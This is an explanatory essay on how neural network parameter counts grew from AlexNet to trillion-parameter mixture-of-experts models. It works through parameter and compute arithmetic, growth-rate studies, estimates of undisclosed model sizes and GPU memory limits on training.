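# Parameter counts and the difficulty of training large neural networks, from AlexNet to billion-parameter diffusion models

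## What a parameter count measures and the ways training can be hard

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses, which include weights, which it multiplies by, and a much smaller number of biases, which it adds. Most parameters start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are close to the right ones. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a network's size. AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and turned computer vision towards neural networks, had about 60 million. Within a decade, image generators had billions and language models had hundreds of billions.

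Four things are commonly said to make neural networks hard to train beyond a certain size: device memory, network depth, an instability that sets in at very large scale, and the cost of computation and data. Forecasters should care which explanation is right, because each implies a different obstacle to further growth. The explanations are difficult to compare unless "size" and "hard" are defined precisely, and AlexNet is small enough to make that possible.

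### How AlexNet works

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet, a network of eight layers that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next layer. The number of layers is the network's depth, and the size of a layer is that layer's width. Between layers, AlexNet replaces every negative number with zero. Without some step like this, the eight layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

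AlexNet's last three layers are fully connected, so every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with a separate weight for each pair. Its first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies small blocks of weights, called filters, at many positions across the image, so a filter that responds to an edge in one corner responds to the same edge in any other. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a survey of the hardware side of the field, calls this reuse of weights "weight sharing".

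Training proceeds in steps. AlexNet processes a batch of 128 images and produces its guesses (the forward pass), and the program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong they are. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient: for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Finally it moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight w with gradient g, the rule of Krizhevsky and colleagues was

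v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − εg, and then w ← w + v

Here ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. v carries over most of the previous step, so steps in a consistent direction grow larger, and the middle term pulls each weight slightly towards zero. The team started the learning rate at 0.01 and divided it by ten three times during training. One pass through the 1.2 million training images takes about 9,400 steps, and the team made roughly 90 passes, or about 840,000 steps in all.

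Training took five to six days on two GPUs, with the network split between them. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip designed for drawing computer graphics. It performs many simple calculations at once, which neural networks require.

### Counting the parameters

The published layer dimensions are enough to count the parameters by hand. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. Each filter has 363 weights and one bias, so the layer has 34,944 parameters. The sixth layer, the first fully connected one, takes 9,216 inputs (a 6 × 6 grid with 256 values at each point) and produces 4,096 outputs. Each output has one weight per input and a bias, so the layer has 9,217 × 4,096 parameters, or nearly 38 million.

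| Layer | Dimensions | Parameters | Uses of each weight per image | Multiply-adds per image (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 34,944 | 3,025 | 105.4 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,456 | 729 | 223.9 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,120 | 169 | 149.5 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 663,936 | 169 | 112.1 |
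| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,624 | 169 | 74.8 |
| 6, fully connected | 9,216 inputs, 4,096 outputs | 37,752,832 | 1 | 37.7 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs | 16,781,312 | 1 | 16.8 |
| 8, fully connected | 4,096 inputs, 1,000 outputs | 4,097,000 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Total | | 60,965,224 | | 724.4 |

The total exactly matches the one in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017). Of these 61 million parameters, 58.6 million (96 per cent) are in the three fully connected layers, and 62 per cent are in the sixth layer alone.

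The five convolutional layers hold the remaining 4 per cent of the parameters, but the network depends on them heavily. None of them holds more than 1.5 per cent, yet accuracy fell by about two percentage points when Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Each use of a weight takes two FLOP, one to multiply it by a number and one to add the product to a sum. A fully connected layer uses each weight once per image, whereas AlexNet's first layer applies each filter at 55 × 55 positions and so uses each of the filter's weights 3,025 times. Because of this reuse, AlexNet's convolutional layers account for 92 per cent of the arithmetic with only 4 per cent of the parameters.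 *MPNA* (2018), which presents a hardware accelerator for such networks, classifies convolutional layers as heavy on computation and fully connected layers as heavy on memory.

The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why. For each layer the program must work out how the loss depends on the layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that information, and each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass did. A forward and a backward pass together therefore cost three times the forward pass, and the whole run comes to

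724 million multiply-adds × 2 FLOP × 3 × 1.2 million images × 90 passes ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The factor of three is slightly too high, because the first layer has no earlier layer to pass gradients back to. Omitting its input gradients lowers the total by about 5 per cent.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reached the same figure by the same method and then checked it against the hardware. Two GPUs with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second each, running for five and a half days at a third of that peak, would perform 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. The one-third is an assumption, so the two figures agree more closely than the method can justify. Epoch AI measured 30 to 75 per cent of peak on single GPUs running convolutional networks, which would put AlexNet between 4.5 × 10¹⁷ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate is reliable at least to an order of magnitude.

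For language models there is a shortcut. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of network that processes text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. In a transformer almost every weight works exactly once per token, which costs two FLOP forward and four backward. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a study of how the loss of language models falls as they grow, therefore estimates training compute as six FLOP per parameter per token, or

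C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in the text. For a network 1,600 units wide that reads 1,024 tokens at a time, the omitted work is only about 5 per cent of the total, but its share grows with the length of the text.

Studies differ in which parameters they include in N. The 2020 study excluded embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers, because its formulas fitted better without them. The later Chinchilla study revisited the same question and counted every parameter, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out.

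For AlexNet, with images in place of tokens, the rule gives 6 × 61 million × 108 million ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is about twelve times too low, because AlexNet uses each weight twelve times per image on average, and the rule counts only one use. Epoch AI's safer version for the forward pass counts two FLOP per connection, and counts a weight again at every position where the network applies it.

A parameter count doesn't measure compute or depth. ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, has 60 million parameters, about as many as AlexNet, but it has 152 layers to AlexNet's eight and needs 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image, about sixteen times as many. GoogLeNet, from 2014, has only 7 million parameters, but it has 22 layers and needs twice as many multiply-adds as AlexNet. These figures come from *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*.

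Transformers can vary just as much in shape. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* covers networks of roughly 1.5 billion parameters with between 6 and 207 layers. With the parameter count fixed, though, the loss varied by only a few per cent over a wide range of depths and widths. This partly explains why the parameter count became the headline figure for language models, since it predicted how well they performed even though models with the same count could be built very differently.

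### Dense models and mixtures of experts

AlexNet is a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every input. Many of the largest language models today are mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parameters. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes the mechanism. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, a pair of fully connected layers that processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with n parallel blocks, the experts, and adds a small router that computes a score for each expert. Only the k experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer's output is the weighted sum

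y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h)

over those k experts, where h is the token's current list of numbers, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(h) is its weight, derived from the router's score.

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts: total parameters, which it stores, and active parameters, which it uses on any one token. Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token, has 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). If s is the number of parameters that every token uses and e is the number in one expert, added up over all layers, then s + 8e = 47 billion and s + 2e = 13 billion, so e is about 5.7 billion and s about 1.7 billion. Mixtral therefore needs as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter model but only as much arithmetic per token as a 13-billion-parameter one.

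The gap between total and active parameters is far wider in more recent models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, with 16 of 896 experts used for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion total parameters. Its active count is also 49 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is therefore 60 per cent larger than Mistral Large 4 by total parameters, the figure usually quoted, but the two models do about the same amount of parameter arithmetic per token.

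For these models, the N in C = 6ND has to be the active parameter count. Researchers already use this count to decide how much data to train on. The experiments in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), for example, use about 20 training tokens per active parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total count would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, about 33 times too much, whereas for AlexNet the parameter count led to an estimate that was too low.

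Image generators can also be mixture-of-experts models. *REACT* (2026) converts a dense diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, into mixture-of-experts versions. Two of these versions have 489 million active parameters per token, but one has 1.61 billion parameters in total and the other has about 2.20 billion.

### Five senses of "hard to train"

People who call a network hard to train may have any of five different problems in mind.

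A large network may not fit in memory. The devices must hold the parameters, their gradients, the optimiser state (extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter, such as v in AlexNet's rule) and the activations (layer outputs kept until the backward pass has used them). The total parameter count matters here. One copy of Kimi K3's parameters in a 16-bit format takes about 5.56 terabytes, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese article on how Moonshot trained the model. That would fill about seventy GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and the gradients, optimiser state and activations raise the requirement to tens of terabytes. If a network does not fit, training fails before the first step, for reasons unrelated to learning.

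A network may fit in memory and still fail to reduce its training error, the error on the examples it trains on. More data will not fix this. One cause is the vanishing gradient. The backward pass carries the gradient through the layers one at a time, and if each layer shrinks it by a tenth, less than 0.2 per cent is left after 60 layers and the earliest layers hardly change. This problem depends on the number of layers, however many parameters they contain.

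Training may diverge, meaning that the loss rises and does not recover, sometimes after a long stretch of successful training. Too high a learning rate can cause this, and so can signals that grow as they pass through the network. A signal that grows by 10% per layer is about 300 times larger after 60 layers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports frequent numerical instability when many layers were stacked with a new type of connection between them. To address this, it restricts the matrices that carry signals along those connections so that they cannot enlarge the signals.

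It may train smoothly and gain nothing from its size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* fits a formula for the loss L that a network of N parameters reaches on D tokens of text:

L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

Suppose there are only a billion tokens. The formula then gives a loss of 3.34 with 10 million parameters, 2.96 with 100 million, and 2.79 with a billion. The loss cannot fall below 2.74 however large the network is, so adding ten billion parameters to a billion-parameter network would barely reduce it. In practice, large networks trained on small datasets can also overfit, doing better on the training examples but worse on new ones.

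Finally, training may work at every step but cost more than anyone is willing to pay. The compute required grows faster than the network if the data has to grow with it. At 20 tokens per active parameter, the rule C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², so ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute. The cost also depends on how well the hardware is working. According to 华尔街见闻, capacity is no longer a barrier for a model of Kimi K3's size, but it is still difficult to move data between thousands of chips, keep them busy, and get good learning out of the computation.

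A network can be hard to train in several of these ways at once. AlexNet needed two GPUs to fit in memory, overfitted its 1.2 million training images without measures to prevent it, and took most of a week to train.

The four explanations emphasize different problems. If device memory set the limit, larger networks were hard to train because they did not fit. In the argument from depth, the problem is training error that would not come down. Researchers who stress instability at scale are concerned with divergence. The argument from compute and data combines two senses of difficulty, since larger networks needed too much compute and gained little from their size without more data.

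## How network size grew from 2012 to 2026

If training became hard at a particular size, published networks should cluster below that size until researchers find a way past it. The table below lists well-known image classifiers and language models from AlexNet to PaLM, followed by some of the largest models of 2025 and 2026 whose sizes are public. Up to 2022, the parameter counts come from the developers or are calculated from the layer dimensions they published.

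The recent figure for Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI, and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the figure for its predecessor. The DeepSeek figure comes from the company's model card, and the Mistral figure comes from Franzen's article. The figure for Grok 4 is less well supported because it relies on a remark by Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models. According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, Musk told an investor conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4.

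| Year | Model | Kind | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | image classifier | 61 million | 61 million |
| 2014 | VGG-16 | image classifier | 138 million | 138 million |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | image classifier | 7 million | 7 million |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | image classifier | 60 million | 60 million |
| 2018 | GPT (the first) | language model | 117 million | 117 million |
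| 2018 | BERT-Large | language model | 340 million | 340 million |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | language model | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | language model | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
| 2019 | T5 | language model | 11 billion | 11 billion |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | language model | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| 2022 | PaLM | language model | 540 billion | 540 billion |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | language model | 3 trillion | not disclosed |
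| 2025 | Kimi K2 | language model | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | language model | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | language model | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | language model | 1 trillion | 49 billion |

Among the classifiers, more parameters did not reliably mean higher accuracy. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet both come from the 2014 ImageNet contest. VGG-16 has twenty times as many parameters, yet the GoogLeNet team won. The right category was missing from the GoogLeNet team's five best guesses on 6.7 per cent of images, against 7.3 per cent for the VGG team. Both teams averaged the outputs of several networks, and when the VGG team compared single networks, its own did slightly better. Even in that comparison, GoogLeNet was nearly as accurate with a twentieth of the parameters.

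The reduction in parameters came almost entirely from the fully connected layers. The first of these in VGG-16 takes 25,088 inputs and produces 4,096 outputs, so it has 103 million weights, about three quarters of the network's total. GoogLeNet averages each of its 1,024 final grids of values to a single number, then needs only one fully connected layer, with about a million weights. ResNets, which won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.6 per cent, do the same. The deepest of them, ResNet-152, has fewer than half the parameters of VGG-16.

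The first GPT came out six years after AlexNet and was only about twice its size. GPT-3 followed within two years and was 1,500 times larger than the first GPT. Growth then slowed sharply. PaLM came out nearly two years after GPT-3 and was three times larger. Kimi K3, released four years after PaLM, has about five times as many total parameters as PaLM but a fifth as many active parameters.

Parameter counts generally stayed flat from 2012 to 2018. Researchers had already trained experimental networks with more than a billion parameters in 2012 and 2013, however, so any limit somewhere above 100 million did not apply to everyone. Language models later passed one billion, ten billion and a hundred billion parameters without an obvious pause at any of these sizes.

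### Epoch's growth rates

A list of famous models is a poor basis for estimating a growth rate, because fame and size are related. Epoch AI has therefore collected the sizes of as many notable systems as it could find. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, used 238 of these systems and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of size against date. A straight line on that scale means that size doubles at regular intervals.

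| Period and systems | Number of systems | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018, all | 109 | 39 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 4 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | no trend | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of size that the date accounts for, and after 2018 it is less than a third. The fit is weak because systems from the same month differ enormously in size. The slope is still fairly well determined, since Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 3.5 to 4.3 months for the doubling time of the single trend. A four-month doubling time therefore describes how the middle of the field moved, but is nearly useless for guessing the size of any one model. The fit before 2018 is better partly because the period is longer, and 66 years of growth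 are easier to distinguish from the scatter than four.

Villalobos and colleagues split the models after 2018 at 20 billion parameters because the models seemed to form two clusters, but they warn that dividing so small a sample by both time and size risks overfitting. Sorting systems by size before measuring how fast size grows also removes some of the growth, since a line of models drops out of the lower group once it passes 20 billion parameters. An ordinary line of language models could well have grown faster than one doubling every eight months.

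Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, covered 139 systems from 1952 to 2021. It found no change in the growth trend in 2011 or 2012, when deep learning took over, in any of the fields it examined. Epoch AI inferred that neural networks had been improving steadily and had by then caught up with rival methods. If AlexNet had succeeded by removing an obstacle to size, parameter counts should have jumped soon afterwards. The analysis did find that growth in language models sped up at some point between 2016 and 2018, after which their doubling time fell to between four and eight months. Epoch AI called the evidence for both findings weak.

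The two studies disagree about the period before the break. Epoch AI estimated by eye that network size doubled every 18 to 24 months between 2000 and 2016–2018. The later regression gives a doubling time of 39 months, or about half that growth rate. It starts in 1952, and a little over half of its systems date from after 2010, so the few very early ones strongly influence the slope. The estimated trend before 2018 therefore depends on the starting year.

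Neither study establishes why language models began growing so quickly. Epoch AI wondered whether researchers had come to see the advantages of larger models, or whether a new architecture such as the transformer had made size more useful. Villalobos and colleagues add that growth in training compute sped up about three years before growth in model size. Language models have many parameters for the compute they use, so a shift towards language models would raise the typical parameter count even if compute grew smoothly. If so, the 2018 break partly reflects a change in the kinds of models researchers were building.

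### What the datasets include and leave out

Several systems with huge parameter counts were easier to train than their size would suggest. Word2Vec, the clearest case, learns a list of numbers for each word in a vocabulary, and these lists make up most of its parameters. A vocabulary of a million words with 300 numbers each needs 300 million parameters, five times as many as AlexNet, but each training step changes only the lists for the few words it involves. The largest version of Word2Vec had around 10 billion parameters, more than Megatron-LM had in 2019. Villalobos and colleagues excluded Word2Vec as an outlier. Including it would make growth before 2018 look faster and the change in growth rate after 2018 look smaller.

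Mixture-of-experts models distort the record in a similar way. Villalobos and colleagues found that two early mixture-of-experts systems from Google, GShard and the Switch Transformer, made the size of language models above 70 billion parameters appear to fall between 2020 and 2022. Without those two systems, the trend was flat. The Switch Transformer had about 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has in 2026. The largest system in Epoch AI's first dataset was a Facebook recommender system with 12 trillion parameters. Recommender systems, like Word2Vec, keep most of their parameters in lookup tables.

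Villalobos and colleagues counted only the largest model from each paper. The GPT-3 paper describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, but only the largest is included. The same rule excluded a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM and a 39-billion-parameter version of the Korean model HyperCLOVA, which would have helped to fill the sparse range between 20 and 70 billion. The resulting series tracks the largest model each project built and shows little about the sizes people used from day to day.

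Epoch AI also acknowledged that its dataset favoured academic papers in English and papers that stated their parameter counts, "in particular larger models that were developed to test the limits". The preference for larger models matters for judging whether large networks were hard to train, because the dataset contains the attempts that worked. A team that failed to train a very large network in 2016 would probably have published a smaller one or nothing.

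### Growth since GPT-4

The trends of 2018 to 2022 did not last. Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If the largest models had kept doubling in size every four months after PaLM, the record that month would have been about 3,700 trillion. Doubling every eight months would have produced 45 trillion, and the slow trend from before 2018 would have produced 1.3 trillion.

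Epoch AI's database is now far larger, with over 3,700 models in November 2026 according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which charts the data. The rules for notability have changed too. A model can now qualify by having over a million monthly users or costing over a million dollars to train, as well as by its citations, benchmark results or historical importance. The cost rule favours large models. The user rule brings in commercial products, whose developers often keep parameter counts secret.

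For such models, the database has only estimates. Epoch AI labels each record "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which correspond to 90 per cent intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The label reflects the least certain of three quantities (parameters, compute and the amount of data), so the parameter count may be better known than the label suggests. But if the count is the uncertain part, a speculative entry of one trillion parameters could mean anything from about 30 billion to 31 trillion, a range larger than most of the changes anyone would want to measure.

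The gap in the public record begins with GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI has never disclosed its size, and the commonly used figure of 1.8 trillion total parameters is second-hand. When Epoch AI announced that it had added GPT-4 to an earlier version of the database, it cited Minerva, a Google model with just over half a trillion parameters, as its example of how large models had become.

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) argued from speed and price that frontier models had shrunk since GPT-4. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30. Using a model of inference costs, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but thought the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.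 Erdil guessed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion.

Speed and price are indirect evidence of a model's size because they also depend heavily on the active parameters and the hardware. A mixture-of-experts model can become faster and cheaper without losing many of its total parameters. But open models, whose sizes anyone can check, followed the same trend in those years. By late 2024 Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, outscored the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks. According to Scientific American, the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had 540 billion parameters in 2022, and by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could pass that score.

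Erdil attributed the shrinkage mostly to economics. After ChatGPT, running models for customers became a large part of their cost, and a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Developers also learned to train small models on the outputs of large ones. Kimi K2 took about as much compute to train as PaLM, although PaLM used seventeen times as many parameters on each token. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, so the rule C = 6ND gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens with 540 billion parameters, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

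Some people also suspected that making models larger no longer improved them enough to be worthwhile. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its disappointing reception strengthened that suspicion, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

Open models have grown again since then. The largest open language model of 2024, by Erdil's account, was Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Kimi K2 had a trillion in July 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro became the largest in 2026, well ahead of Kimi K2.6 with 1.1 trillion and GLM-5.1 with 754 billion, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reported. Kimi K3 passed it that July. From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, the total parameter count nearly tripled in a year, and the number used per token more than tripled to 104 billion, about a quarter of the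 number Llama 3.1 used.

Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters, but the base model for Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. Musk announced in April 2026 that models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training, 凤凰网 reports. Either might become Grok 5, which Musk's company had planned for the first quarter of 2026 but had still not released in early December.

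Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) cites a much lower estimate from the market analysts Omdia, who found that frontier models have gained only about 5 per cent a year in parameters since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. By the time of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, total parameters had grown ninefold since GPT-3 but not at all since the Switch Transformer.

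### Estimating undisclosed sizes

Kimi K3 is the largest open model, but its developer, Moonshot AI, reports that it performs worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, so the table above omits the most capable systems. Researchers have begun to estimate the missing parameter counts from the knowledge the models contain.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of closed language models from how many obscure facts they know. Such facts cannot be worked out by reasoning and have to be stored, so a model that knows more of them must have more parameters. Earlier experiments suggest that a language model holds roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The year a university opened takes about 9 bits, and so at least two to five parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity,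 tested 93 open models of known size, and found that the share of correct answers rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted the score better than the active count did.

The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence, who re-ran Li's code for a critique published online, found that these estimates depended on how the code handled negative scores. Wrong answers cost a point, so small models, which guess often, should often have scored below zero. Contrary to the paper's description, the code raised every negative score for a grade to zero. This flattened the lower end of the line relating score to parameter count, so an extra 0.1 in a model's score implied 4.8 times as many parameters, compared with 2.3 times without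 the adjustment.

Benjamin and Lawrence also judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrongly answered, many because several researchers or places share a name. After both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They accept the idea behind the method but regard the sixfold drop as a sign that it is too sensitive to such choices, and they do not offer the lower figure as the true size. Li's revised paper removes the penalty for wrong answers and replaces single figures with ranges from about a third of each estimate to three times it.

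Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, uses a related signal, how often a model correctly predicts the next token in fragments of widely copied texts, to estimate a lower bound on its size. By this measure, some developers' models have grown a great deal from one generation to the next, while others have stayed under what looks like a fixed size limit.

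In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80 per cent chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Two years later, outsiders cannot confidently tell whether the forecast was right. Even for GPT-5.5, one of the two estimates is above GPT-4's reputed 1.8 trillion parameters and the other is below, so public evidence does not show whether OpenAI's largest models have grown or shrunk since 2023.

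## The view that device memory set the limit

The memory explanation goes back to AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues said the size of their network was limited by the memory of the GPUs available in 2012 and by the training time they were willing to tolerate. They found that ImageNet's 1.2 million training images were enough to train networks that were too big for one GPU. They expected their results to improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and larger datasets.

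Their GPUs were two GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. The team put half the filters of each convolutional layer on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Layer 3 and the fully connected layers take input from both cards. Filters in layers 2, 4 and 5 take input only from their own card, so a filter in layer 2 has a depth of 48 although layer 1 has 96 filters. This arrangement kept traffic between the cards low, but it also removed about 1.4 million weights that the network could have had on a single large GPU.

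The team also trained a version of AlexNet on one GPU, with half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers. The two-GPU version's error was 1.7 percentage points lower when only the first guess counted and 1.2 points lower when any of five guesses did. But the one-GPU version had about as many parameters, because it kept the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers at full size. AlexNet therefore needed the second GPU because of the outputs its extra filters produced, not because of its parameters alone.

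Dean, Corrado and colleagues at Google also saw GPU memory as a limit. They wrote in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* that a GPU sped up training very little when a network did not fit in the GPU's memory, which was typically less than 6 GB, and that researchers often shrank their data or networks to fit. The team used large clusters of ordinary processors instead.

Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, estimated that a GPU of the time could handle about 250 million parameters under data parallelism, in which every GPU holds the whole network and processes different examples. At 4 bytes each, the parameters take 1 GB. Training also needs a gradient and a momentum value for every parameter, which brings the total to 3 GB and leaves 1 GB on their 4 GB cards for everything else.

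Adding more GPUs would not have helped much, because the machines had to share their gradients after every step. Sending one gigabyte of gradients over ordinary Ethernet, at one gigabit per second, took at least 8 seconds. A GPU needed only milliseconds per image to compute the gradient. At 5 milliseconds per image, it would finish a batch of 96 images in about half a second and spend about 94 per cent of its time waiting for the network. Coates and colleagues bought InfiniBand, a faster network used in supercomputers, which carried up to 56 gigabits per second and could send the same gigabyte in a seventh of a second.

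Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues were still making this argument in 2021, when they described a "GPU memory wall" in *ZeRO-Infinity*. They wrote that the largest dense models had grown a thousandfold in three years, while the memory of a single GPU had grown fivefold, from 16 to 80 GB.

### Memory per parameter

AlexNet's training rule uses three numbers for each parameter: the weight, its gradient, and the running step v. In the standard 32-bit format each number takes 4 bytes, so training needs 12 bytes per parameter, not counting activations.

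Large language models mostly use a different optimiser, Adam. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and uses them to give every parameter its own step size. Developers usually combine Adam with mixed precision, which means doing most of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format because GPUs are much faster at it. The small changes made at each step can vanish in 16-bit rounding, so the program also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, add up the cost as follows:

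2 (16-bit weight) + 2 (16-bit gradient) + 4 (32-bit weight) + 4 (average gradient) + 4 (average squared gradient) = 16 bytes

Mixed precision halves the memory needed for activations but does not reduce the total for weights, gradients and optimizer state. With Adam, that total is 16 bytes per parameter, the same as in plain 32-bit arithmetic, which stores four numbers of 4 bytes each. Some mixed-precision programs also keep a 32-bit copy of the gradients, which raises the total to 20 bytes, the figure Rajbhandari and colleagues used in 2021.

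| Model | Parameters | 16-bit weights alone | 32-bit with momentum (12 bytes) | Mixed precision with Adam (16 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 million | 0.12 GB | 0.73 GB | 0.98 GB |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 18 GB | 24 GB |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 350 GB | 2,100 GB | 2,800 GB |

AlexNet's 0.73 GB takes up a quarter of the memory on one GTX 580, and the activations need additional memory. For a batch of 128 images, one copy of the outputs of its 650,000 neurons takes 0.33 GB at 4 bytes per output. The backward pass also needs the normalised and pooled outputs of the early layers, and a gradient for every stored output. Together these bring the activations to about 1.3 GB and the total to about 2 GB. Krizhevsky and colleagues published no breakdown, but training images and temporary buffers presumably took up much of the remaining memory.

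Image networks still had this problem in 2018. In *GPipe*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) found that an accelerator with 8 GB of memory could train a version of AmoebaNet, an image classifier, with at most 82 million parameters. That was only a third more than AlexNet, on a device with nearly three times the memory. The parameters, with their gradients and optimiser state, took about 1 GB, and the activations took 6.3 GB. The memory needed for activations may partly explain why image classifiers stayed at around 100 million parameters or fewer for so long, but it also made parameter count a poor guide to whether a classifier would fit.

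For a language model of GPT-2's size, both parts matter. Its 24 GB would fit on the larger, 32 GB version of the V100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of the time. The number of activations in a network of this type is roughly 12 × width × layers × tokens per text × texts per batch. GPT-2 is 1,600 units wide and has 48 layers, so a batch of 32 texts of 1,024 tokens each produces about 30 billion activations, which take up 60 GB in 16-bit format.

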